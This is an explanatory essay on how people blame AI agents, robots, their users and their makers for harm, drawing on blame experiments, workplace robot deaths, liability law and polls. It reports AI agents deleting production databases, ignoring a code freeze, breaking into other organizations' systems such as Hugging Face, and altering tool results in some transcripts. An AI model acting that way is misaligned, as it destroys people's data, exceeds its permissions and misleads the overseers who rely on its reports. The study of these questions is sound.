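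The comparison with a box in the headlines came from the police. It may be roughly right, since a machine that grips whatever sets off its sensor will grip a man as readily as a box. But the robot could only have mistaken a man for a box, as the headlines suggested, if it had some way of telling them apart, and a simple box-stacking robot may have none.

SunStar's headline *Robot crushes worker to death* makes the robot the subject of the sentence, but it describes a movement, and readers can accept it without believing that the robot decided anything. The story mentions two other recent accidents in the country. In 2022 a robot fatally crushed a worker at a milk factory, and in March 2023 another seriously injured a man who was examining it at a car-parts factory.

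The Courthouse News headline *Work Robot Blamed for Michigan Woman's Death* is more ambiguous. Wanda Holbrook, a maintenance technician, died in July 2015 when a robot crushed her head in a plant that made trailer hitches. Her employer was not a party to her husband's lawsuit, which alleged that the robot had malfunctioned. "Blamed" could therefore mean only that he thought the robot had caused her death.

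Korean headlines about the Ottogi death in 2026, which also involved a palletizer, had a different emphasis. 설's headline was about a restart with a worker still inside, and 최's was about inadequate safety measures. By then Ottogi had explained who pressed the button, whereas the first reporters in 2023 had little more than a preliminary remark from the police.

Describing the 2023 death as a robot's mistake has also affected how people count AI accidents. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, lists the death as incident 599 and includes the Telegraph's story among its reports. Anyone who counts AI deaths from the database without checking each case would include this man's, even though police said the machine simply moved boxes.

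## Do people blame the AI more when it chooses its own means?

In Carro and Lagnado's experiments, people blamed the AI more when it chose its own means. Participants blamed the user far more than the AI when the user ordered it to hack a bank, but they blamed the AI more than the user when it chose hacking by itself. Most experiments with robots had similar results, though the effect was sometimes much smaller.

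### The bank-hacking experiments

Carro and Lagnado recruited nearly 700 people in the UK and the US through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. In the basic story, a widely used AI breaks into hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank and causes millions of dollars in losses. Participants rated how much they blamed the AI and its user, Henry Brown, on separate scales from 0 to 100, so they could blame both fully or neither at all.

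The first experiment, with 50 people, used only the version in which Henry asks the AI to "generate money quickly" and the AI chooses to hack. Participants gave the AI an average blame rating of 78 and Henry 45. Of their explanations, 26 percent mentioned intent or foreseeability, 20 percent autonomy and 18 percent a broken norm.

The second experiment compared all three levels of autonomy, with 52 to 56 people reading each version. Henry wants money for a political campaign in every version. At the high level, he only mentions his political plans, and the AI forms a goal of gaining influence and hacks the bank to fund it.

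| Version | Blame | Cause | Could foresee the outcome | Likelihood of the loss without this party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henry orders the hacking | AI 47.4, Henry 86.7 | AI 62.2, Henry 82.0 | AI 51.9, Henry 81.0 | AI 21.8, Henry 24.0 |
| AI chooses the means | AI 73.7, Henry 49.7 | AI 79.5, Henry 50.9 | AI 68.9, Henry 42.3 | AI 19.0, Henry 41.0 |
| AI also chooses the goal | AI 73.2, Henry 49.4 | AI 78.1, Henry 48.0 | AI 69.3, Henry 41.3 | AI 29.1, Henry 48.3 |

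Blame for the AI rose by 26 points when it chose the means, and blame for Henry fell by 37. When the AI also chose the goal, neither figure changed by as much as one point. Ratings varied so much from person to person that the experiment could easily have missed a true difference of ten points between the medium and high levels. Still, there is no sign that people blame an AI with its own goals more than one that picks a terrible way to do what somebody asked.

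Participants assigned the AI some blame even when it had only done what Henry told it to do. Its average blame rating was 47, close to the middle of the scale. They rated it higher as a cause (62), so some of them seem to have treated cause and blame as separate questions.

About fifty people per version is a small sample, but the main result appeared again in two later experiments with new participants. In one, blame for the AI rose from 49 to 68 when it chose the means. In the other, which described the AI as two components, blame for both rose by more than 20 points.

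### When the AI gives the instructions

Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that the AI gives an instruction and Henry hacks the bank. In one version the AI tells him to infiltrate the accounts, and in the other it tells him only to generate money. The table shows the results alongside those for the original stories.

| Who instructs whom | Instruction | Blame for the AI | Blame for Henry |
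|---|---|---|---|
| Henry instructs the AI | Hack the bank | 47 | 87 |
| Henry instructs the AI | Generate money | 74 | 50 |
| The AI instructs Henry | Hack the bank | 57 | 87 |
| The AI instructs Henry | Generate money | 26 | 94 |

In every role, Henry got more blame than the AI. The gap was widest for following an order to hack, at 87 for Henry and 47 for the AI. It was narrowest for choosing to hack unprompted, at 94 and 74. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see a human as free to refuse an order and an AI as much less free. If so, an AI that chooses its own means would seem more like a person who could have acted differently.

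### Developers and components

The fourth experiment added the AI's developer to the story. In the version where Henry orders the hacking, the developer had discovered during testing that its system could suggest attacks on banks, and released it anyway to beat competitors. In the version where the AI chooses the means, the developer had not done enough security testing, and Henry had left the AI unsupervised while he bought groceries.

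When Henry ordered the crime, participants gave him 88 points of blame, the developer 78 and the AI 49. When the AI chose the means, the developer got the most blame, at 82, followed by the AI at 68 and Henry at 36. People who blame an AI for acting on its own may therefore still blame its developer. Henry's blame was 13 points lower than in the matching story without a developer, even though the story with a developer gave participants an extra reason to blame him. The AI's blame did not differ significantly between those two stories.

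The developer had cut corners in both versions, so these figures don't measure how much people would blame a careful developer. OpenAI is more like the careless developer, since it missed early signs of trouble before its agents broke into Hugging Face. The stories also left out whether an AI can be legally at fault, a question that affected where people placed blame in a separate mock-juror experiment.

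The fifth experiment split the AI into a language model, which interprets the request and plans the steps, and an "agentic tool", which carries them out. When Henry ordered the hacking, the model got a blame score of 48, the tool 50 and Henry 93. When he asked only for money, the model got 70, the tool 79 and Henry 28.

This result fits poorly with the idea that people blame whatever chose the means. In the story, the language model worked out the plan and directed the tool, yet participants blamed the tool slightly more. They may have done so partly because the tool was closest to the harm. The wording may also have mattered, since the story described the tool as acting "autonomously", whereas the corresponding part of a real agent is usually ordinary software.

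### Autonomy or a guilty user?

The first two versions of the bank story differ in Henry's guilt as well as the AI's autonomy. Henry is described as "a malicious user" in the first version, so participants might have blamed the AI more in the second only because there was no longer an obvious villain. The statement in the second version that the AI "took the initiative" also pushes participants towards blaming the AI more.

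The comparison between the medium and high levels avoids this problem, because Henry orders no crime in either. The AI had more autonomy at the high level, but people blamed it the same amount. If blame simply rose with autonomy, it should have risen again.

The role swap offers some evidence that the AI's choice mattered. Participants blamed the AI 26 points more for hacking when Henry had not told it to hack, but blamed Henry only 7 points more when the AI had not told him to. If they were only looking for somebody else to blame when no instructor was guilty, the two increases should have been similar. But Henry's blame started at 87, which left little room for an increase, so this evidence is suggestive at best. A case in which the AI follows an innocent order with disastrous results would have been a better test, but Carro and Lagnado did not include one.

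Hacking a bank is also a crime, while the agents at Replit and PocketOS destroyed data during ordinary work, and that difference probably affects blame. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) ran three studies with 628 people, using stories about driving, medicine and the military in which a human and a machine each acted independently. Participants blamed whichever one had broken a norm, whether human or machine. An agent that ignores an explicit code freeze may therefore attract more blame than one that misreads an ambiguous instruction, even if both chose their own means.

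People also seem to blame a robot more when its failure looks like a lack of effort than when it looks like a lack of ability, according to an experiment by van der Woerdt and Haselager described in *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021). A database deletion could look like either, depending on how the victim describes it.

### Accidents with robots

In experiments about workplace robots, the harm is closer to a blunder, because nobody in the stories is trying to commit a crime. Furlough, Stokes and Gillan gave 164 people descriptions of accidents involving a human and a robot, according to the NC State press release *Darn You, R2! When Do We Blame Robots?* Inverse reports that there were 18 hypothetical scenarios. In some, the human operated the robot, and in others the robot was autonomous and the human only monitored it. Participants divided the blame among the human, the robot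 and the environment.

A robot without autonomy got almost as little blame as environmental factors, and an autonomous one got almost as much as the human. The press release has a stronger version, in which people "usually blamed the robot" when it was autonomous, but according to the paper's abstract, humans still got the most blame overall. The result supports the claim without relying on a criminal user, but it has a similar weakness, because a human who only monitors a robot has less control over the accident than one who operates it.

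Kim and Hinds (2006), in *Who Should I Blame?*, studied how a robot's autonomy and transparency affect whom people hold responsible. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, cite that study and work by Furlough and colleagues as evidence that people blame autonomous systems more than systems that rely on human input.

Dawtry and Callan (2023), in *Hazardous machinery*, changed much less between versions. Across 24 settings, they described accidents in identical words except that the cause was either an "autonomous robot" or a "machine". In one, a worker is repairing a conveyor belt at a car plant when a metal rod that the robot or machine is moving impales the worker's shoulder. The stories did not mention any choice by the robot or machine.

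The "autonomous" label alone raised blame by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale in the first study, with 145 people, and by 0.35 points in the second, with 143. That is about 5 or 6 percent of the scale's length, compared with 26 percent in the bank-hacking story. Blame for the manager responsible for safety, which only the first study measured, did not change. The stories differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, but the contrast suggests that calling a machine autonomous raises blame much less than saying it decided to do something wrong.

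Even the small effect may not reflect blame alone, since one of the three questions behind the score was about whether the machine had caused the accident. It is also unclear which word produced the effect, because "robot" may suggest a human-like machine with or without "autonomous". Headlines about the palletizer that killed a man in South Korea in 2023 could have had a similarly small effect by calling the machine a robot, and perhaps a larger one by saying that it had mistaken him for a box.

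People also seem to blame robots they have met, not just those described in questionnaires. University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012) describes an experiment in which a humanoid robot called Robovie miscounted participants' results in a scavenger hunt and denied them a $20 prize. Most of them argued with Robovie, and 65 percent later said it was at least partly to blame. The experiment does not show how much of the blame depended on Robovie seeming autonomous.

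### Mind perception

Psychologists often explain these results through mind perception, people's judgments about which mental capacities something has. They distinguish agency (the ability to plan, choose and control oneself) from experience (the ability to feel). For example, someone who thinks a robot can plan a route but cannot feel pain sees it as having high agency and no experience.

In Dawtry and Callan's studies, the "autonomous robot" label raised agency ratings by about 0.3 points, and people who saw more agency in a machine also blamed it more. Ratings of experience were close to the minimum under either label, which suggests that people will blame a machine without imagining that it has feelings. But the agency and blame ratings came from the same questionnaire, so some participants may have blamed the machine first and then rated its agency higher to match. Dawtry and Callan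 consider this unlikely but did not test it.

Their third study varied the robot's abilities directly. The 282 participants read about an armed humanoid robot that killed a civilian girl when it fired in unclear circumstances during a raid on a terrorist's compound. In one version the robot had basic sensors. In the other it had sophisticated sensors, was better at recognizing people and objects, and had less human oversight. Participants gave the sophisticated robot 3.5 points of blame out of 7 and the basic one 3.0. They gave the commanding officer 5.0 in both versions, and the robot's operator slightly less.

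This is better evidence that perceived agency increases blame, but another possible reason is that a robot that can recognise people has less excuse for shooting the wrong one. Participants still blamed both humans much more than the robot, even when the robot had little oversight.

Giving an AI a personality can also make it seem more like it has a mind. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* summarises experiments by Minjoo Joo on incidents such as racist automatic photo tags. Some participants read descriptions that gave the AI a name, age, height and hobby. Participants who saw the AI as having a more human-like mind tended to blame it more, and when they had to divide the blame, they assigned less to the company. The Replit agent's statement that it had "panicked" might have a similar effect on readers.

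People's beliefs about machine minds are not very consistent. Stuart and Kneer describe a survey of 2,399 people by Gray, Gray and Wegner, in which respondents credited a social robot with more self-control, planning and thought than dogs or babies. They also describe a study in which Banks asked participants directly whether a particular robot had a mind, and about 60 percent said no. People may use words such as "decided" because these words make it easier to predict what a machine will do, and may then blame the machine partly because of the words.

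Stuart and Kneer tested whether people mean such words literally. They told some participants that a farm robot knew its fertiliser would pollute groundwater, and let them choose weaker descriptions, such as "knew" in quotation marks or "had information". Participants were unwilling to use these. At least in this story, they seem to have accepted that a robot can know things in much the same sense as a person.

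### An attempt to change perceived autonomy

Lima and colleagues tried to vary autonomy in a different setting and failed. In their third study, 538 people read about a hospital's AI system that decides how urgently patients need care. The system classes a patient as non-critical despite symptoms of a heart attack or kidney failure, and in some versions the patient dies. Some participants read that the system had learned which patients to prioritise without explicit rules from its developer, while others read nothing about how it had learned.

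Afterwards, participants rated how much control the developer had over the decision. The extra sentence changed those ratings so little that Lima and colleagues treated the manipulation as unsuccessful and left it out of their main analysis. It had no significant effect on blame either. They warn that this doesn't show that autonomy is irrelevant, because an experiment can't measure the effect of a belief it failed to change.

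The hospital story also differed from the bank story in that the system made the decision itself in both versions, and only the description of its training changed. Most newspaper readers probably learn about an AI's autonomy through similarly brief remarks. If one sentence about learning without rules barely changes people's beliefs, a technical account of how an agent works may also do little to change whom they blame.

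Whether people thought it made sense to blame a machine predicted how much they blamed the AI in all three studies, which had 1,153 participants in total. Lima and colleagues sorted participants' written explanations into categories. Those who pointed to the machine's role blamed it about as much as its developer and user, while those who rejected the idea of blaming software hardly blamed it. A third group described the system as following its programming and blamed it moderately. With these categories included, the statistical model explained 44 percent of the variation in blame for the AI, compared with 3 percent without them.

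The 44 percent probably overstates how well general beliefs predict blame, because people were explaining their own ratings, and an answer such as "the system is to blame" only restates the rating. The disagreement still seems real, though an average can hide it. If some people blame an AI fully and others refuse to blame it at all, the group's average score can land near the middle.

People who emphasised the machine's role also blamed its developer slightly more than others did. Like the bank-hacking results, this counts against the fear that blaming an AI automatically protects the company behind it.

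### Machines compared with people

Many experiments compare a machine with a person who does the same thing, but the claim compares an AI that chooses its own means with an AI used as a tool. An AI could get more blame when it chooses its own means and still get less than a human would. Carro and Lagnado found this pattern when they swapped the roles.

Stuart and Kneer found a similar gap in their main experiment, with 513 people in the US. In the scenario, a human employee, a company or an AI-equipped robot spreads the polluting fertiliser, in some versions knowing the risk. Participants judged the action equally wrong whoever did it, but they blamed the robot less than the human or the company when people in the area became ill.

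Participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when rain diluted the pollution and nobody was hurt. Stuart and Kneer suggest that serious harm makes people wary of letting the responsible humans escape blame. The evidence for this reversal is weak, since the difference was only just statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution and was not significant when the robot didn't know. The robot could make its own decisions in every version, so the experiment does not test whether autonomy raises blame.

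Stuart and Kneer describe studies by Malle and colleagues in which people blamed robots more than humans for refusing to sacrifice one person to save several. Hong and Williams found that people blamed an AI as much as a human for making a racist parole decision. The type of act matters, and people are not consistently harder or easier on machines.

In vehicle studies, how much people blame the car depends on what it is compared with. Dawtry and Callan cite an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people blamed a self-driving car for an accident more than an ordinary car, but less than the ordinary car's driver. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, nearly 5,000 respondents put more of the blame on the human when a human and an intelligent car shared control and both made mistakes.

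The claim also implies that a user gets less blame after handing a task to a machine. McManus, Mesick and Rutchick, in *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm*, compared drivers and soldiers who caused harm themselves with people who had left the same job to an autonomous vehicle or robot soldier. Participants blamed those who had handed over the job less, and the less involved the human was, the more blame they directed elsewhere. This agrees with the fall in Henry's blame. Because the jobs in this study were legitimate, that fall is unlikely to depend entirely on the change from a criminal order to a harmless one. Blame ratings cannot show whether people also find the machine's conduct more frightening or outrageous.

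## Who ends up blamed when the AI cannot be held to account?

Participants in Carro and Lagnado's experiments could give an AI 74 points of blame out of 100 without anyone having to pay, but a court can't award damages against an AI. An AI system is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it, and it has no money. A victim can collect for the AI's share of the fault only if somebody else is held responsible for it. Those who might be blamed instead are usually the company that made or deployed the system, the person who used it and the person it harmed.

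### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that learning machines may leave nobody to blame. People normally hold a maker or operator responsible for a machine because that person could predict and control what it would do. If the machine learns its behaviour, its makers may no longer be able to do either, so blaming them seems unfair, and blaming the machine makes little sense.

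Matthias worried that nobody would be blamed, but Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the wrong person could be. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the human operator nearest to an automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system's reputation.

One objection to Matthias is that some organization chose to deploy the system, and people can always name that organization. A company that cannot predict its agent's behaviour knows that it can't, so it can keep the agent away from valuable data or buy insurance. The law already treats employers roughly this way. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for wrongs that employees commit in their work, even if the employer was not careless. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing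 the Victim?*, cite a Pennsylvania case in which the jury put 19 percent of the fault on an employee and 45 percent on the employer. The court added the two figures, and the 64 percent total passed the state's threshold for making the employer liable for the other defendants' shares as well.

This objection is more convincing about who should pay than about who deserves blame. It also doesn't settle which organization should be held responsible. PocketOS chose to use a coding agent, Cursor chose to sell it, Anthropic supplied the model, and Railway chose to accept deletion requests without confirmation.

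### An experiment with mock jurors

Nguyen and colleagues tested onto whom people shift an AI's share of the fault. They recruited 199 US residents with at least a bachelor's degree. Each person judged two of four invented lawsuits over a $100,000 loss, which gave 398 sets of answers.

In one story, a scammer fakes a kidnapping with a cloned voice. In another, a man with a kidney condition falls ill after following advice to fast that a friend had added to an AI diet plan. In the third, an AI system learns an author's unpublished novel from an uploaded file and reproduces parts of it for strangers. In the fourth, an agent deletes a shop's data.

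Participants first learned a simplified legal test of fault. An action counted only if a careful person would not have done it, the harm would probably not have happened without it, and that kind of harm was foreseeable. The experiment then had three phases:

1. Participants divided 100 percent of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the AI's user and the AI itself.
2. They learned that the AI was not a legal person and could not bear fault, and divided the 100 percent among the other three.
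3. They learned how the law turns these percentages into money, and divided the fault again while a calculator showed what each defendant might owe.

Of the 190 participants who passed the reading checks on both stories, 69 (36 percent) gave the AI some share of the fault, however small, in at least one story. The rest gave it none, although they could have. Counting each story separately, participants gave the AI some fault in 25 percent of answers.

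People seem to have blamed the AI less here than in the bank-hacking story. One likely reason is that the training told them to look for a lack of reasonable care, and reasonable care is an odd thing to expect of software. Another is that each point of fault they gave the AI had to be taken from someone else's share.

Across the four stories, a causal link between the AI and the harm seems to have affected blame more than whether the AI visibly chose its own means, though the stories differ in too many ways to be sure. In the data-loss story, the agent decided by itself what to delete, and 37.1 percent of answers gave it some fault. In the manuscript story, the system only repeated text it had learned, yet 39.6 percent of answers gave it some fault. The figure was 15.6 percent for the fake kidnapping and 9.5 percent for the diet plan, where nothing showed that the AI's output had caused the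 harm.

Seeing more of a mind in AI did not predict blame well either. Participants who thought AI was more capable of planning and self-control, or of feeling, assigned it barely more fault. The correlations were 0.12 and 0.11, and both could be due to chance. This is a weak test because the questions were about AI systems people use every day, not the ones in the stories.

### Where the AI's share went

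Three participants happened to divide the fault in the manuscript story identically in the first phase, but their answers differed once they could no longer blame the AI.

| Share of fault (%) | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, with the AI | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| Participant A, without the AI | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Participant B, without the AI | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
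| Participant C, without the AI | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

Participant A gave the AI's whole 15 percent to the company that deployed it. Participant B scaled up the other three parties' shares proportionally to total 100 percent, so the deployer's share rose from 40 to 47 percent. Participant C reduced the deployer's share by 10 points and added 15 points to the victim's and 10 to the user's.

Nguyen and colleagues call a shift of the AI's fault to the user or the victim "blame leakage". They measured it in two ways. In the first, they assumed that the deployer should take over the AI's entire share of the fault, so both B and C show leakage. By this measure, 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73 percent) showed leakage. The fault shifted only to the user in 31 of these, only to the victim in 23, and to both in 17.

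The second measure assumes that all three shares should grow in proportion, as B's did, so only C's answer counts. This gives 26 of 95 answers (27 percent). It leaves out two answers in which the AI had all the fault, because no one else had a share to scale up. Both measures ignore shifts of up to one percentage point or a tenth of the AI's original share, whichever is larger.

The range from 27 to 73 percent therefore reflects disagreement about where the AI's fault belongs, since there is hardly any uncertainty about what people answered. The higher figure is right for anyone who thinks a company should answer for its AI as it does for an employee, a view that Nguyen and colleagues discuss but do not fully endorse. The lower figure is better evidence that people changed their minds about the humans involved, because simple rescaling cannot explain it.

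Even 27 percent may overstate the effect of the legal information, because no comparison group repeated the task with the AI still on the list, and some people change their answers whenever they are asked again. Participants also heard that the AI could not bear fault but were not told who should answer for it. One wrote, unprompted, that if a machine cannot be held accountable "then its creator should bear the burden". A judge's instruction to that effect might reduce leakage considerably.

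Leakage can cost the victim a lot of money. Under a rule that deducts the victim's own share of the blame, the author could claim $90,000 with A's answer and $75,000 with C's. If each defendant also owes only their own share and the user has no money, the author would receive $55,000 with A's answer and $30,000 with C's.

Learning about these consequences rarely changed the answers. Some participants were told of a legal threshold at which the payment jumps, such as a rule that a deployer with at least 51 percent of the fault may have to pay for the user as well. In the third phase, 10 of their 258 answers crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 from people who had not been told of one. One person raised the deployer's share from 10 to exactly 51 percent and justified this by assuming that the company had promised the user the manuscript would be safe, though the story mentioned no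 such promise.

### The data-loss story

In the data-loss story, the owner of an electronics shop shares a server with a neighbour who runs a restaurant. The shop owner leaves his files unlabelled and ignores two emails recommending a free backup feature. The restaurant owner gives an agent the password and asks it to fix his slow website, without mentioning the shop. The agent finds the server full, assumes that order data more than a week old no longer matters, and deletes it without asking. The story resembles what happened at DataTalks.Club, where the founder had put two projects into one setup to save money.

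Once the AI was excluded, participants assigned an average of 41.2 percent of the fault to the shop owner, who had lost the data. He would then recover about $58,800 of his $100,000 loss under a rule that deducts the victim's share of fault, and nothing in a state that bars any victim who is partly to blame. Some states bar only victims with at least half the fault. He would also recover nothing there under 17 of the 51 answers in one group, which put his share between 50 and 70 percent.

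Most of the 41.2 percent is probably not leakage, because Nguyen and colleagues made the owner in the story careless, and the average includes the many participants who had never blamed the agent. They report leakage only for the four stories combined.

The participants' written explanations show two ways of blaming an agent. One participant gave it 65 percent of the fault because it had deleted business data "without checking with anyone first", and put no separate blame on the company that made it, which "wasn't directly involved". Another gave the agent 35 percent but pointed out that it could delete only what the deployer's settings allowed. For the first participant, blaming the agent shielded the company. Carro and Lagnado's averages, in which a careless developer got more blame than the AI, can hide people who reason like the first participant.

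Participants were well educated, had passed an entry test and worked alone from a one-paragraph story. Real jurors hear evidence and argue with each other. The participants also had no stake in the outcome, unlike the people who argued over PocketOS.

### The dispute over PocketOS

PocketOS was both the agent's user and its first victim, so blame not placed on the agent could fall only on the suppliers or on PocketOS itself. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane blamed the suppliers. He called the deletion a Cursor failure, a Railway failure and a failure of backup design, and used the agent's "confession" as evidence against the company that had sold him the agent.

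He accused Cursor, which made the agent, of advertising guardrails that did not work. He called Railway's failures "arguably worse" because they were part of its platform's design and affected every customer with live data there. He put off the question of Anthropic's responsibility for the model to a later post and said PocketOS had contacted lawyers.

Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, attributed the deletion to a "rogue customer AI" with a token that allowed everything, in a statement quoted in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). The phrase presents the agent as the wrongdoer and as belonging to PocketOS, Railway's customer. But Cooper also acknowledged that the part of Railway's software the agent used lacked the usual delay on deletions. Abdelwahab, also of Railway, wrote that he did not mean to criticise agents or the people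 building with them, and that the assumptions behind the company's interface no longer fitted all its users.

Crane was angry at Railway partly because he had to wait for an answer. A Railway employee explained that a support engineer had thought someone else was already handling the request (Chandler, 2026, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*). Railway restored the data within 30 minutes once Cooper and Crane were in contact, and Crane publicly credited Cooper with acting fast. How a supplier behaves after a failure can apparently affect how much people blame it, and a questionnaire about a finished story cannot measure that effect.

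Some headlines gave Anthropic more prominence than Crane's own complaint did. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* put the model first, although the line below also named Cursor and Railway's infrastructure. Leib's headline named Cursor. ABC News had asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, but Leib's article quotes neither, so the public argument was mostly between Crane and Railway.

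Other people blamed Crane's company. *Empty Pockets*, a commentary on the software-disaster site The Daily WTF, argued that Cursor's dangers were well known and that letting the agent run without strict supervision was foolish. It pointed out that users can switch off the approval step for connections to outside services such as Railway. That criticism doesn't quite fit the incident, because the agent sent its request to Railway directly instead of using the connection Railway provides for agents. It would apply if PocketOS had also let the agent run commands without approval.

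Crane accepted little of this blame. He told ABC News that he had thought the company was protected and that he remained "extremely bullish" on AI. Grigorev took more of the blame. Chandler notes that he listed his over-reliance on the agent first among his lessons from the loss at DataTalks.Club. None of Grigorev's later safeguards involved changing the agent.

Elish's idea only partly fits Crane. He was the nearest human and some commentators blamed him, but he had more control than the operators Elish describes, since his company had chosen the agent and stored the token. The car rental businesses had much less control. They lost their bookings through a chain of suppliers they had not chosen, and the main parties to the argument treated them only as victims.

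### When a robot kills a worker

The employer and the manufacturer are the usual targets after a robot kills someone, and the law strongly influences which of them the family sues. American workers' compensation generally pays for deaths at work regardless of fault, and in return it bars most lawsuits against the employer. Robert Williams's family therefore sued Litton, which had built the storage system, rather than his employer, Ford. Wanda Holbrook's employer was likewise not a party to her husband's lawsuit. A lawsuit against the manufacturer is therefore weak evidence that the family blamed it more than the employer.

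At the Ottogi plant in South Korea, the labour ministry examined the employer's duties and found that nobody had applied the required lockout. A different investigation could easily have blamed only the co-worker who pressed the reset button. He was the nearest human, and a lockout would have made his mistake harmless, so he is a clearer candidate for a moral crumple zone than Crane.

The robot hardly matters in these disputes, partly because safety rules set out what people must do before entering a robot cell, and an investigator can check whether they did it. Crane and Railway had no equally settled rule to apply, and argued over whether the customer should have known what a token could do or the supplier should have made it safer.

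### What the law says about an agent's acts

US law has no general rule written for AI agents. A victim normally has to show that a person or company was negligent, or failed to take reasonable care. Negligence is hard to show when an agent does something that neither its user nor its maker expected, so legislators have started to change the rules.

California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else, such as the user or the victim, was at fault.

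In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected what it understood to be Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling, and the tribunal ordered the airline to pay him. The case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, was a small claim about bad information, so it offers limited guidance on agents that delete data or enter other people's systems.

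The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that companies release from 9 December 2026. Claimants must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but they don't have to prove negligence. If several companies are liable, the victim can recover the full amount from any of them. The directive compensates only individuals, and covers their lost data only if they did not use the data for professional purposes, so PocketOS could not have used it to claim for its bookings.

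Colorado also passed a law in May 2026, effective January 2027, that divides fault between the developers and deployers of automated decision systems according to how much each was to blame. The rule on dividing fault applies to discrimination claims, so it would not help a company that lost a database either.

Nguyen and colleagues propose that American states adopt joint and several liability for careless deployers and users of generative AI. A victim could then collect full damages from any careless defendant who can pay, usually the company. This would help when fault shifts to a user who cannot pay. It would not help when fault shifts to the victim, as happened in 23 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the rule could burden smaller developers.

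For a company that buys an agent, the contract may matter more than any of these laws. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's business terms from mid-2025 limit their liability to twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. A customer paying $200 a month could usually recover at most $2,400, however much damage the agent did. Replit's chief executive promised Lemkin a refund, but as a gesture of goodwill. These limits bind customers who agreed to them but would not normally bind a third party such as Hugging Face.

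A customer may also struggle to get evidence, because the provider may hold the logs. Those logs may be unreliable too. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation of the Hugging Face breach that found agents had altered the results their tools returned in about 7 percent of the transcripts reviewers examined.

One proposal is for providers to deposit money to back specific promises, such as that an agent will email only people on an approved list. An independent verifier would check a tamper-evident record of the agent's actions and pay the user if the agent had broken the promise. The user would also be paid if the provider failed to produce the record within three days. In tests, the system caught at least one violation in 63.6 percent of the runs that contained any, and in 79.8 percent after the researchers made agents record permissions more explicitly. The system can enforce only rules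 that software can check, so it could not enforce a promise to use good judgment.

### What people in Britain expect

The British public mostly blames the company behind an AI when it intrudes on other people's systems. YouGov asked who was most responsible when AI systems gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computers during internal testing. Fifty-six percent chose the company that built and deployed the AI, 14 percent chose the researchers or engineers involved, and 8 percent chose government or regulators. Another 7 percent chose the company whose systems the AI had entered, and 14 percent didn't know. Sixty-four percent wanted companies to be legally liable for damage their AI causes.

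The careless shop owner, by contrast, got 41 percent of the fault, which suggests that people readily blame a victim who ignored a warning but seldom blame one just because a stranger's agent broke in. The two results can't be compared exactly, because YouGov asked who was most responsible, while the mock jurors divided the fault.

In a survey reported in TechRadar's *'You could be responsible for what your AI does'*, one in seven Britons feared that an AI agent of their own could get them into legal trouble, and many said they would blame its designer. InternetUA's *84% британців не готові передавати ШІ-агентам значний контроль* (2026) describes what appears to be the same survey, conducted by Censuswide among 2,000 adults, and puts the figure at 14 percent overall and 21 percent among those aged 18 to 24. Jonathan Armstrong, a lawyer quoted in the InternetUA article, expects the person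 using an AI to be responsible for the consequences in most cases, even when its actions surprised them.

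## Is a machine acting on its own more disturbing than a person misusing one?

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that just over half of Americans are more concerned about people using AI to do harm than about AI agents doing harm by themselves. A third are more concerned about the agents. This is strong evidence against the claim that autonomous machines disturb people more, but it is not decisive, because the poll measured which danger worries people in general and the claim is about how they react when something has gone wrong.

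"Disturbing" can also refer to either fear of what may happen next or outrage at what someone has done, and one can rise without the other. A shop owner who reads that an agent wiped a rental company's bookings may fear for her own records without being angry at anybody. If she reads that a fraudster cloned a child's voice to demand a ransom, she may be furious but no more afraid, because she already knew about such scams. Blame is different from both, so the higher blame scores for an AI that chooses its own means do not show that people were more frightened or more outraged.

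Even a direct question about fear may not measure how people feel. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in which 27 percent said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two top issues. Some who expect extinction may leave AI out because they feel no politician could prevent it, but it's hard to believe that a quarter of voters dread extinction and rank two other issues above it.

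### The Quinnipiac poll

Quinnipiac published its results on 30 September 2026, about two months after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems. Quinnipiac's announcement mentioned "recent warnings about rogue AI agents". If anything, the timing should have raised concern about agents.

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, quotes the question behind the poll's headline: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Thirty-eight percent of respondents were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned, adding up to the headline's 73 percent. Another 14 percent were not so concerned, and 11 percent were not concerned at all.

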